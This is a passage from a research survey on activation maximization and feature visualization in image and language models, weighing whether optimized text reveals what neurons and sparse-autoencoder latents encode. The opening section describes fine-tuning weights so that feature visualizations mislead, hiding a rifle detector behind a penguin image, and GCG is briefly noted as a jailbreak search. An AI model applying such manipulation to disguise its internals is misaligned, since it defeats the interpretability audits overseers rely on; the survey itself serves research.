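*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) describes a manipulation that is harder to spot. Inspecting the architecture would reveal the components that Geirhos and colleagues added, but this method changes only the weights. It fine-tunes the feature's response to the images that a search is likely to pass through, so that the gradient leads from the usual starting noise to a picture the manipulator has chosen. The fine-tuning also aims to keep activations on real images close to their original values.

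Researchers made the visualization of ResNet-50's "wolf spider" output resemble a Dalmatian, while the network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. In a weapon detector trained to treat assault rifles as harmless, they made the visualization of the rifle feature look like a penguin, though the feature still separated rifles from other images perfectly. In tests on a smaller image task, larger networks were generally easier to manipulate without losing accuracy. An ordinary architecture can therefore contain a feature whose maximum is unrelated to the inputs that naturally activate it, although the researchers had to train the networks deliberately to produce this mismatch.

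Natural examples exposed both manipulations. The rifle feature's 100 most activating images included no penguins, and the spider output's top 100 included one Dalmatian, ranked first. Testing on held-out natural images would also expose them, because "penguin" would predict the rifle feature's activations badly. But max-activating examples aren't a complete defence, because an adversary can manipulate them too, as Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) had already shown in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*.

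It can also be unclear whether an attack has changed the explanation or the feature itself. Bareeva and colleagues raise this problem with *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024), which also manipulates visualizations by fine-tuning. The fine-tuning maintains the network's accuracy but doesn't explicitly preserve its internal activations, so the new visualization may partly reflect a real change in how the network works.

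### Running the comparison on text

The layer-by-layer check would work on language models with a few changes. A researcher would choose a feature, collect natural passages and optimized strings that activate it, and record the activations of all earlier layers at the token where the feature peaks. Pairs of natural passages that activate the same feature would give the upper baseline, and pairs that activate different features would give the lower one. Unusual human-written text, such as code or lists full of typos, would help show whether optimized strings differ from ordinary prose more than other unusual text does. Choosing strings and passages that activate the feature about equally would also help, because very high activations could themselves change the correlation.

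No one appears to have published this test for strings optimized to activate a feature. The closest experiment is in *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023), which tested how well models recall facts when given prompts written by people or prompts found by a search for accuracy. To ask which continent a place belongs to, a person might write "belongs to the continent of" after its name. A search produced "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" instead. In the smaller of two OPT models, prompts found by search gave the right answer 43% of the time, compared with 30% for human prompts.

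Kervadec and colleagues measured the overlap between the units that different prompts activated in the model's feed-forward layers, on a scale from 0 to 100. They included a third type of prompt, made of optimized vectors that don't correspond to any tokens. Overlap was between 33 and 66 for prompts of the same type and between 13 and 26 for prompts of different types. A linear classifier could also distinguish any two types using the activations in any layer. The few units most typical of the searched token prompts tended to respond to things like code fragments and special symbols, although in the larger model they also responded to many ordinary words.

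This resembles the result in InceptionV1, but the target was a correct answer rather than the activation of one feature, and a model can presumably reach a correct answer in many ways. Human prompts that activated similar units also tended to give the same answers (correlations of 0.60 and 0.66 in the two models). Between human prompts and searched token prompts, the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.01, so overlap in the units they activated was a very weak predictor of whether they would give the same answer.

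The "EX'd" neuron in Pythia would be harder to assess because its triggers "for example" and "i.e." share no words and may activate it through different units. If they do, the upper baseline would already be low, and a researcher would have to compare the optimized string with each phrase separately before calling its route unnatural.

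## Neurons in BERT: optimized words and misleading natural examples

Researchers first tried to optimize text for single neurons between 2018 and 2023, mostly by adapting the method used for images. Tokens can't change by small amounts as pixels can, but a language model converts each token into a vector, called its *embedding*, and a search can change this vector gradually. However, only tens of thousands of points in the embedding space correspond to tokens, so a search that moves freely will nearly always stop at a point that no text can produce.

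### Blends of words

*Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) compared several ways to avoid this problem in Imaginet, a small model that reads image captions. One half predicts the next word of the caption, and the other half predicts visual features of the scene.

The simplest method was to optimize the embeddings directly and then replace each one with the embedding of the nearest word. On average, the optimized embeddings had a cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest word (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), so the replacement changed the input a great deal. The other methods filled each position with a weighted blend of all the words in the vocabulary and optimized the weights. Without limits, the weights can become very large or negative. A *softmax* function makes them positive and ensures they add up to one, but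 the best input may still be a blend of many words.

The last method, *Gumbel-softmax*, pushes each position towards a single word. It adds random noise to the logarithms of the weights, divides the result by a number called the temperature, and applies the softmax again. The temperature falls during the search. Without the noise, a blend of 60% one word and 40% another would stay the same at a temperature of 1 but become 98% and 2% at a temperature of 0.1. The search can therefore try blends early on and still finish close to real words.

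Only Gumbel-softmax found five-word strings that activated neurons more than the best five-word sequences in the captions. One target was the language half's output for the word "race", which should be high when "race" is likely to come next. The best caption sequence, "finish line at a horse", had an activation of 9.45. Gumbel-softmax found "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", which reached 13.32 and suggests that motorbikes also raise the activation. This is plausible because motorbikes race too, but a longer list of captions might have shown the same thing.

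The strings for the visual half also rarely contained function words such as "a" or "the", which suggests that this half does not respond to them. Natural captions could hardly have shown this, because they are full of function words whether a neuron responds to them or not.

But Poerner and colleagues assumed from the start that a higher activation means a better representation of the neuron, which is close to assuming that optimized text is evidence of what the neuron encodes. For one visual neuron, the caption sequence with the highest activation was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", and the optimized string was "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas". Every word in the optimized string except "fangs" names a food. A deletion test could show whether "fangs" contributes to the string's higher activation or is just left over from the search.

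*What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) applied Gumbel-softmax to BERT, a much larger model that Google published in 2018. BERT reads a whole sentence at once and computes a vector at each token's position. Each search started from one of the ten sentences in a large corpus that activated the chosen neuron most, so it only had to improve on a good example. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570. But the search couldn't reliably reach even its starting activation, and it failed more often when it could change the whole sentence than when it could change one word.

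Bäuerle and Wexler also replaced the blend at each position with its highest-weighted token and tracked how the activation changed. Early in the search, the blend activated the neuron much more than the resulting sentence did, and the gap narrowed only as the temperature fell. Thompson and colleagues cite this work to support the claim that moving an optimized embedding to the nearest token can lose the activation. Bäuerle and Wexler took the top token of a blend rather than the nearest token to an embedding, but activation was lost for the same reason, which is that the search had optimized an input that wasn't text.

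In one case they tested every word in the vocabulary at the position being changed and found that "hands" activated the neuron most. The search had already given "hands" a very low weight and ended up choosing among the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron strongly. In another case "for" produced a high activation, but none of the words with similar embeddings were among the thirty most activating. A gradient measured near those words would give little indication that "for" was worth trying.

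These are failures of the search, so they don't show that the neurons lack a readable meaning. The method worked better when it targeted the activations of a whole layer, especially an early one, where it often recovered much of the original sentence.

Even when optimized vectors work well, the words nearest to them may not explain why. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) optimized vectors to make GPT-2 perform a classification task while keeping them close to the embeddings of an unrelated text. When the task was judging whether film reviews were positive, the words nearest to the vectors reproduced the unrelated text almost exactly (98% word overlap), yet the constraint lowered accuracy only from 92.4% to 91.9%. Khashabi and colleagues deliberately searched for misleading vectors and optimized for a task instead of a feature, but an ordinary search could also find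 such vectors. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, the later method that found the "EX'd" string, avoids the problem by scoring only strings of real tokens.

### Vectors that no word produces

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, dropped the requirement that the result be text. They argue that forcing the search to end on words would hide anything a neuron encodes that lies between words in the embedding space or outside the region words occupy.

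They sampled 77 neurons from each of BERT's 12 layers, 924 in total. For each neuron, they optimized one unconstrained input vector, placed between BERT's start-of-text and end-of-text markers. They then tried each entry in BERT's vocabulary in the same position and recorded which one activated the neuron most.

The optimized vectors reached an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the most activating words. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.124, which suggests no real relation in meaning, since in the same space "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest to the optimized vector wasn't the word that activated the neuron most.

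Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons don't encode words. They also call it unfaithful to describe a neuron by its most activating word, because that word produces so little of the neuron's potential activation. That argument treats the optimized vector as the correct account of the neuron. But BERT never receives such a vector in training or in use, so the activation of 42.5 isn't part of the neuron's response to any string.

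Suppose a neuron's activation were 1.28 on "sofa" and "couch" and close to zero on every other word. It would be a good detector of those words, even if some unused direction in the embedding space could raise its activation to 42.5. Checking whether real neurons behave like this would require their activations across the whole vocabulary, but the paper's comparison uses only the top word. The conclusion may still be right, since many neurons are polysemantic, but the 3% figure is weak evidence for it. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that the optimized vectors may be adversarial, as images optimized without regularization often are. They tested only single words without context, so they could have missed neurons that respond to phrases.

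In a second experiment, for each of 100 words, they selected the neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's highest activation for any word. They then optimized a single vector to maximize the group's average activation. With groups of 10 neurons, the word nearest to the optimized vector was never the chosen word. With 250 neurons it was in 67% of cases, and with 450 in 65%. They suggest that BERT may encode words in clusters of 250 to 450 neurons.

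But the word determined which neurons went into the group, and the paper acknowledges that this may seem circular. Fewer unusual vectors can activate 250 neurons at once than can activate one, so a large group may be enough to identify the input. If so, the result is better evidence of how to keep a search near words than of how BERT stores them. The extra targets seem to work like a regularizer, since with 450 neurons the optimized vector's activation was only 1.7 times that of the chosen word, compared with 33 times for single neurons.

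### A neuron with different examples in each corpus

Relying on natural text alone has problems too. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026), which presents a newer search method, argues that Olah and colleagues' objection also applies to text, because a corpus may not separate a topic from the language people write about it in. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) documents the more basic problem that a feature's description can depend heavily on the choice of corpus.

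The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, taken from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the final-layer vector at the start marker, which is often used as a summary of the sentence. They treated each of the vector's 768 numbers as a neuron.

The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most were questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences began with a date and described events, including one about a British pilot who rammed a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher with only one of these corpora could have confidently described the neuron in a way that didn't fit the other two.

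To see how common this was, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and recorded any pattern they found. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron or a random direction, and others contained random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not which kind of set it was. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. Across the four corpora, neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

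Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations:

- The corpora occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and a simple classifier can tell them apart with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along a direction in one region may have little in common with those furthest along it in another.
- BERT places similar sentences close together. The top sentences for a direction may be neighbours that share a topic, even if the direction as a whole doesn't track that topic.
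- People see patterns too readily. For 38% of the random sets, one annotator found a pattern and the other didn't.

The second explanation accounts for the patterns in random directions. The researchers tested it by measuring how much the distances between a direction's top sentences overlapped with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 when annotators had seen a pattern and 0.010 when they hadn't. The difference is statistically significant, but both overlaps are so low that neighbouring sentences may be only part of the explanation.

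Some neurons do track something consistently, though reading a neuron's ten top sentences is a poor way to find out what. The researchers also tested whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single corpus, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. The same trend appeared in all four corpora for only about 1.6% of pairs, but that is far more than chance would produce.

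Part of the disagreement between corpora may also arise because their top sentences activate the neuron to different degrees. When the researchers compared the top ten activations for the same neuron in two corpora, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. The best sentences in one corpus may be mediocre examples compared with those in another, and listing the activations next to the sentences would show this.

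### Checking an optimized string against several corpora

People often defend an optimized string by showing that it resembles the feature's max-activating examples. If a search on neuron 221 produced a string full of song titles, the string would resemble the neuron's top examples from the Quora questions, but not those from the novels or the question-answering dataset. A string full of dates would look like an exploit next to the Quora examples, although sentences that begin with dates are among the neuron's natural triggers in other corpora. Comparison with a single corpus therefore gives only weak support for the evidence reading when the string matches, or for the exploit reading when it doesn't.

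Agreement across several corpora is stronger evidence, because a coincidence caused by one corpus's topics is unlikely to recur in the others. But all four of Bolukbasi and colleagues' sources are mainly English prose, so they would be little help in judging a string made of code fragments. A fair test would include at least one corpus where the string's parts are common and others where they are rare.

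Even then, looking only at the top examples can't reveal that a description is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that activates only on pictures of pets. Every picture that activates it shows an animal, so "animal" fits the top examples as well as "pet" does. The error appears only when someone checks pictures of bears or flamingos and finds the neuron inactive. Huang and colleagues' test would catch the same error in a description taken from an optimized string, because the test includes inputs that fit the description.

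Results from two corpora can also differ by chance. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues had a language model describe SAE latents, then scored each description by how well a model could predict the latent's activations from it. The ten best-scoring latents on the Pile and the ten best on C4, another collection of general web text, overlapped less than expected from random selection. But the top ten changed about as much when the researchers drew a different random sample from the same corpus.

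The descriptions stayed similar when the corpus changed, according to two automatic measures. This could mean that SAE latents are less prone to the illusion than BERT's neurons, or that the measures are too coarse to detect it. Either way, a researcher who finds different patterns in two corpora needs to know how much two samples from one corpus would differ. For neuron 221, this would mean randomly splitting the Quora questions in half and comparing the top ten sentences from each half.

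## A neuron in Pythia-12B that responds to "for example"

The "EX'd" string came from *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization* (EPO), a search that Thompson and colleagues designed to find strings that activate a feature strongly at several levels of fluency. EPO scores each string by its activation minus the fluency penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the string's mean cross-entropy.

The best $\lambda$ depends on the feature. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO once on each of six neurons and published the best strings it found at different levels of fluency. At $\lambda = 0.4$, the highest-scoring published string for neuron 3 of layer 17 (L17.N3) is "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or", with a cross-entropy of 4.5. The one for L2.N0 begins "Record Company) and other discoursing folkspackage" and has a cross-entropy of 7.6. Giving up fluency raises activation much more for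 L2.N0 than for L17.N3, so a penalty that keeps the text readable for L17.N3 is too weak for L2.N0.

EPO therefore keeps eight strings at once and scores each with a different $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10. In each of 300 rounds, it makes 32 one-token variants of every string and keeps the variant that scores best at each $\lambda$. Every 30 rounds it discards all but one string, which helps it escape local optima. One run takes about 200 seconds and produces a *Pareto frontier*, a set of strings in which those with higher activation are always less fluent. With a single string and no penalty, EPO is the same as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search that other researchers developed to make chatbots produce objectionable content.

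Researchers can check the method on the model's outputs, because they know what training rewards those outputs for. Thompson and colleagues searched for strings that make "dog" the most likely next token by the widest margin. They rejected any string containing "dog", because the search otherwise often repeated the word. One result was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", where "dog" is a sensible next word. The string with the widest margin was mostly code fragments, but it began with "canine". For "grand", the search found text about a retail centre that ends in "speaks during its", presumably because "grand opening" would follow. The strings for "AI" are harder to explain.

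### Strings that activate L10.N5

The neuron that responds to "for example" is L10.N5. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on it 60 times from different random strings. The highest activation in each run varied from 2.4 to 10.2, and the highest among strings with a cross-entropy below 5 varied from 0 to 8.6. A researcher who ran EPO only once could easily have concluded that nothing activates this neuron strongly. Random choices during the search also affect the result. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG repeatedly from the same string on 50 SAE latents, the median gap between the best and worst results was a fifth of the latent's highest natural activation.

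These are some of the strings that activated L10.N5 strongly, in order of cross-entropy:

| End of the string | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| "(ie example, if" | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| "Exsample" | 5.04 | 3.89 |
| "(i.e" | 5.37 | 4.95 |
| "For exampl," | 8.06 | 6.85 |
| "for EX'd example" | 8.85 | 7.25 |
| "(so for example" | 10.13 | 7.68 |
| "example f.ie." | 7.43 | 8.02 |
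| "example," | 10.16 | 8.16 |
| "ejemplo" | 7.64 | 9.66 |

The two strongest strings end in ordinary, correctly spelled phrases but begin with odd text, as in "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example". This string activates the neuron 2.8 more than "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", which ends in the same three words, so the difference must come from the open bracket or the text before it. Several of the published strings mention percentages, prices, columns or phone numbers. The neuron may respond more to examples in technical instructions, or the search may have found tokens that raise the activation by accident. Placing "so for example" after ordinary sentences from manuals and from novels would help distinguish these explanations.

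Thompson and colleagues also collected the 64 passages that activated L10.N5 most in 500 million tokens of the Pile. The optimized strings covered the same range of activations and cross-entropies as these passages and extended far beyond it. At a cross-entropy of 4, close to the Pile's average, they reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the natural passages did. Sixty runs of the search test about 4.6 million strings, or 55 million tokens, roughly a ninth of the text scanned for the natural passages. But 500 million tokens is only a small part of the Pile, and the rest may contain stronger examples.

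The paper also reports that activations above 5 seem to come almost entirely from phrases about examples, whereas many other prompts produce activations up to 5. A search for the maximum would not reveal this, because it keeps only the highest-scoring strings. The description "introduces an example" may therefore fit the neuron's strongest activations but not most of the others. It could pass Huang and colleagues' test if only activations above 5 counted as active, but fail if lower ones counted too.

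How much the lower range matters depends on how later layers use the neuron's output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one token in 10,000 introduces an example and produces an activation of 8, while one in 100 has nothing to do with examples and produces an activation of 3. Over 10,000 tokens, the example phrase contributes 8 to the total activation and the unrelated tokens contribute 300. If later layers respond in proportion to the activation, most of the neuron's influence comes from the unrelated tokens, but if they respond only above some threshold, the description could be nearly complete. Thompson and colleagues give the cutoff of 5 as an impression. Counting natural activations above and below it would show how much of the neuron's activity the description covers.

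### A neuron whose strings have no common theme

L3.N1000 was harder to interpret. The strings that activated it most strongly contain words for components ("nodal", "modules", "subsystem"), numbered list items such as "1:" and the word "depending". To see which tokens mattered, the researchers tried 32 replacements at each position and recorded how far the activation fell. The neuron depended mostly on the last few tokens, as neurons in early layers often do. No single description fit the strings, even at the highest activations.

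The search still produced higher activations than the best natural passage, which reached 4.6, so a neuron can respond strongly to optimized text that doesn't explain it. On the evidence reading, the strings might accurately reflect a polysemantic neuron that responds to component names, list numbers and "depending". On the exploit reading, some of these responses might be accidents that natural text never triggers. A simple check would be to look for all three among the neuron's natural examples. If they all appear there, the strings do contain natural triggers, but they still don't show what, if anything, the triggers have in common.

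L10.N5 makes the method look better than it would on a typical neuron. Optimizing text for the six neurons in the earlier experiment, which Thompson and colleagues included to give an unbiased picture, mostly produced strings like "BURG Code and SA 2000-01:9, a". Some themes did persist. All seven strings for L12.N2 end in a version of "not escaped entirely un", although the text before it changes completely. The neuron may respond to this ending, but the strings came from a single run and probably descend from a common ancestor, so the ending could also be an early accident that later rounds kept. Independent runs would help settle this.

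### Searching along random directions

Thompson and colleagues also ran EPO on random directions in the *residual stream*, the vector that passes through the whole network and to which each layer adds its output. In Pythia-12B, this vector has 5,120 entries. They drew 50 random directions at each of seven layers, 350 in total, and looked for text whose normalized activations scored highly along each direction. They compared EPO with trying 1,024 strings of random tokens and with scanning 100 million tokens of the Pile.

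Some vectors are much easier to align with than others, so the researchers rescaled each score $a$ to

$$z = \frac{a - \mu_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{random}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{random}}$ are the mean and standard deviation for random strings scored on the same vector. A $z$ of 7.5 means that the text scores 7.5 standard deviations above the average random string. If the scores followed a normal distribution, it would take about 30 trillion random strings, on average, to find one that high. (The paper's figure of around one trillion is too low.)

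EPO reached the highest scores when it could use any text. It raised the scores at all seven layers, though less in the middle of the network. Among strings with a cross-entropy below 6, roughly the top of the Pile's normal range, the scan of natural text did slightly better than EPO. EPO's advantage therefore came from text that was unusual for the Pile.

A random vector is a good control because nobody has reason to think the model uses it to track a single property. If search reaches high scores along random vectors too, a high score can't show that a feature is meaningful. What matters is the ratio

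$$\frac{P(\text{high score} \mid \text{meaningful feature})}{P(\text{high score} \mid \text{random direction})}$$

and EPO makes the bottom number large. A ratio near 1 would mean that the high score should hardly change anyone's mind. The experiment doesn't show that the ratio is exactly 1, because Thompson and colleagues didn't score real features on the same scale. Meaningful features might reach still higher values of $z$, or reach the same values with more fluent text.

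The results for L10.N5 hint at such a difference. Near the Pile's average cross-entropy, optimized strings activated this neuron more than the best natural passages did, while for random vectors natural text had a slight advantage. But the two comparisons used different cutoffs for fluency, and the researchers put unusual effort into L10.N5. EPO might also have outperformed natural text on the random vectors if it had been run 60 times on each.

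Finding a theme in the top examples isn't enough to show what a neuron encodes either. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that random directions in an image network appear about as interpretable as single units. The images of handwritten digits that scored highest along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same problem with sentences in BERT. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, automated scores can have a similar weakness, since sparse autoencoders with frozen random components came close to fully trained ones on several of them.

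The strongest strings for L10.N5 repeatedly express one idea in different spellings and in two languages, which supports the case for the neuron beyond their high activations. However, a random direction might also produce strings with a common theme, and the paper reports only scores for the random vectors, not their strings. Researchers could test this by running EPO 60 times on each of several neurons and random vectors, then asking readers to look for a common theme without telling them which is which. If readers found themes for random vectors as often as for neurons, the consistency of the L10.N5 strings would be much weaker evidence of what the neuron encodes.

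### Does fluent text make better evidence?

A researcher might try to avoid exploits by considering only fluent strings, which often exist at somewhat lower activations. When Thompson and colleagues accepted scores up to three standard deviations below the maximum for random directions, the most fluent strings had cross-entropies similar to those of passages from the Pile. *ContextBench* (2025) tested several methods on SAE latents and other targets and found a similar trade-off between methods. Searches with access to the model's internals activated their targets strongly but produced awkward text, while prompting another model to write the text produced more fluent text but weaker activation.

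But low cross-entropy doesn't reliably show that people would write a string. "(ie example, if" comes from a string with a cross-entropy of 3.81, almost exactly average for the Pile, yet it stacks several phrases in a way people rarely do. The cross-entropy of "HELSTON but has not escaped entirely un" is also within the normal range. Twelve tokens give a model little context, so even genuine passages of that length are fairly hard to predict, and some odd strings are no harder.

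Cardoso and colleagues directly tested whether a fluency penalty helps, using SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They ran GCG with penalties from 0.3 to 9 on 50 latents, many of them difficult, and higher penalties lowered the activations GCG reached. Three raters, one of them an author, then rated strings for 60 latents from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the natural examples). A fluency penalty of 1 did not significantly change the ratings.

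Without a penalty, strings with higher activations tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.645). The great majority of strings that activated a latent more than any natural example did were interpretable. This counts against a strong exploit reading, on which the highest activations should come from strings unrelated to the natural pattern. Cardoso and colleagues go further and conclude that optimizing for activation recovers meaningful patterns instead of exploiting artifacts.

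The correlation does not fully support that conclusion, because it compares strings for different latents. A latent that responds to a single word is probably easy to activate and easy to recognize, while one that responds to a subtle context may be neither. These differences could produce the whole correlation, even if pushing the activation of any one latent higher made its strings less readable. Comparing strings that activate the same latent more and less strongly would avoid this problem. The raters had also seen a description and natural examples of each latent beforehand, so they were checking for a known pattern, which is easier than working out the pattern from the optimized string alone.

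A newer approach trains a language model to write activating text, which avoids searching token by token. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues gave a copy of the open model Qwen3.6-27B a direction and rewarded it for writing text whose activations in the original model pointed the same way. When the targets were activations from real passages, the text it wrote matched them better than the best passages in a corpus of 10 million tokens. A separate model rated this text as slightly more probable than the original passages. High scores therefore don't always require gibberish, but a fluent solution existed for each of these targets because real text had produced the activation. There may be no fluent text that maximizes a neuron or a random direction.

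De Schamphelaere and colleagues also tested directions with known meanings. For each of 334 concepts, they took the difference between the average activations on 48 texts that expressed the concept and 48 that didn't. A judge model read eight passages written for each direction and chose the concept from ten options. It was right 95.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% for passages from the corpus. This is better evidence than a high activation, because the researchers had fixed the right answer before generating any text. Some of the readable detail may still come from the model that wrote the passages, much as learned priors can add detail to synthetic images. The researchers warn that an account of a direction's meaning can be wrong even when the text aligns closely with the direction.

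### What the misspellings and stacked phrases show

The misspellings of "example" mostly support the evidence reading. People often type "exmaple" by accident, so Pythia's training text almost certainly contains it, and treating it like "example" would help the model predict what comes next. A misspelled word usually splits into different tokens from the correct one, so the neuron must respond to something broader than a single token. Its response to the Spanish "ejemplo" suggests the same. It also responds strongly to "For exam ple" with a line break inside the word, a common fault in text copied from PDFs.

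Now that the search has produced these claims, they are easy to check. A researcher can find every "exmaple" in a corpus with an ordinary text search and run the model only on those passages. If the neuron is active there, "exmaple" is a natural trigger, even if the string that first revealed it was strange.

The stacked phrases are more ambiguous. Thompson and colleagues think the neuron checks for several phrases and activates more strongly when more than one is present. They describe "example f.ie." as most likely an adversarial attack on circuitry that responds to "example" and "i.e.", but also argue that such strings can help explain how the feature works. On their interpretation, "example" and "i.e." are genuine triggers, but the high activation comes from a combination that ordinary text almost never contains.

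The published strings don't establish that stacking raises the activation. The string ending in "(ie example, if" reaches 6.71, while the one with a plain "so for example" reaches 7.34, and much of the activation of the two strongest strings comes from something other than stacking. The strings also have different opening words, which affect the score. A fair comparison would keep one natural opening and vary only the ending, using "for example", "i.e.", "i.e. for example" and "for example for example". The neuron would probably be combining different cues if "i.e. for example" scored highest, but it might simply be responding to the number of cues if the repeated phrase scored just as high.

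Such a test would not show whether the cues reach the neuron through separate units in earlier layers. Thompson and colleagues suggest extending EPO to find strings that activate the same feature through different parts of the network. If "i.e." and "example" activate the neuron through separate units in natural text, and "example f.ie." uses both sets of units at once, only the string's combination of phrases would be unnatural. If the string instead relies on units that neither phrase normally activates, the exploit reading would be right about this string, even though every part of it looks familiar.

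## Optimized text for sparse autoencoder latents

L3.N1000's strings had no common theme, which could mean that the neuron is polysemantic or that the search found strings that activate it by accident. SAE latents should make such cases easier to judge. Training an SAE to reconstruct each activation from only a few latents encourages each latent to respond to one thing. If a latent has only one kind of trigger, a search has fewer unrelated triggers to combine. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable latents from a one-layer language model.

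For many latents, a string can also be checked against Neuronpedia, a public database that lists natural examples for each latent and often a short label written by a language model. Its examples for one SAE on Gemma-2B-IT, a small open model from Google, come from 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. This is less than a hundredth of the text that Thompson and colleagues scanned for L10.N5, so a search can exceed the best natural example's activation much more easily here.

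An SAE has more latents than the activation has dimensions, so the latents' directions overlap. Cardoso and colleagues warn that this overlap can make latents interfere with each other, especially in strings with lower activations.

### First attempts in GPT-2 and Gemma

In 2024, researchers adapted EPO, the search that balances activation against fluency, to latents in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B-IT. They began with an arbitrarily chosen GPT-2 latent that seemed to respond to text about legalization. The first run produced a mostly readable string that activated the latent more than any natural example in about 3 million tokens.

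For Gemma, the researchers chose latents they expected to be interesting, including ones for animal shelters, antonyms and officials refusing to release sensitive information. They compared the strings with quick descriptions based on the natural examples and Neuronpedia's labels, and most of the strings matched. Some of the strongest strings for a "quite" latent mainly repeated the word "quite", much as Nguyen and colleagues' remote control image repeated its buttons. The researchers also published strings for 400 random latents but didn't report how many matched, so the success rate for a typical latent is unknown.

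One mismatch was latent 10681, which the researchers had described as "something is prohibited". Its optimized strings were more about meetings, and they concluded that this description seemed to be wrong. They didn't report testing the meeting description on held-out natural text. A test would need four kinds of passage: prohibitions at meetings, prohibitions elsewhere, meetings without prohibitions, and passages with neither. If the meeting description is right, meetings without prohibitions should activate the latent and prohibitions elsewhere should not. The latent might also activate only when both are present, as in a rule that bars the public from a meeting, in which case each description would be partly right.

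Another possible explanation is that the Gemma search maximized $d \cdot x$, where $d$ is the latent's decoder direction, instead of the latent's own activation. The SAE computes that activation from a separate encoder direction, $e$, as roughly $\max(0, e \cdot x + b)$, where $b$ is a constant.

These scores can differ when directions overlap. Suppose two latents have decoder directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the first has the encoder direction $e_1 = (1, -0.75)$, which cancels the overlap. An activation that belongs entirely to the second latent, such as $x = 10d_2 = (6, 8)$, gives $d_1 \cdot x = 6$ but $e_1 \cdot x = 6 - 6 = 0$. The search would give the first latent a score of 6 even though, with $b = 0$, that latent is inactive. The meeting strings' scores could therefore come partly from a neighbour of latent 10681. Running the strings through the SAE's encoder would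 show whether they activate the latent itself.

Some strings also contained odd word fragments. One of the strongest strings for a latent that responds to repetition included "shenan" without repeating it, and strings for a "Hmm" latent included "unwarran". The researchers suggest that the search was probably choosing tokens that the latent's direction directly makes much more likely as the next token. This could affect the input side because Gemma uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to score them as outputs. If a latent's direction raises the output score of "shenan", the vector for "shenan" points partly the same way. Including the token in the text adds that vector to the residual stream, which can raise $d \cdot x$ even if "shenan" is unrelated to the text that normally activates the latent.

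If this explanation is right, "shenan" is an exploit of the search score, though it still gives some accurate information about the latent's effect on the output. But the fluency penalty may also have been responsible. The researchers found that Gemma gives high probability to fragments such as "increa", "secon" and "maneu" at the very start of a text, so the penalty favoured strings that began with them. They therefore put the usual opening of a chat before each string. "Shenan" and "unwarran" look like fragments of the same kind. Repeating the search without a fluency penalty would help test this, because fragments that only the penalty favours should become rarer.

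### Larger tests with *ContextBench*

*ContextBench* compares search methods on a more varied set of latents. Its 2026 revision uses 205 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers picked them by hand to vary in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or longer passages. They left out latents that are active on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of tokens.

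They ran EPO on 36-token strings, starting from ordinary web text, and tested two variants. EPO-Assist periodically gives the current strings to GPT-4o, a larger language model, and asks for new ones that might activate the latent. EPO-Inpainting keeps the most active tokens and some others, then has a second model fill in the rest. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote text from each latent's label and natural examples, without being shown how strongly its own text activated the latent.

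For each method, the researchers kept the string with the highest activation among those with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range they found roughly in line with human writing. They set the lower limit because very predictable text is often just repetition. The table compares the results with Neuronpedia's max-activating examples.

| Method | Latents on which it beat natural examples | Mean activation (natural maximum = 1) |
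|---|---|---|
| EPO | 95.1% | 3.11 |
| EPO-Assist | 94.9% | 3.56 |
| EPO-Inpainting | 96.9% | 3.79 |
| GCG | 68.8% | 2.11 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 0.45 |

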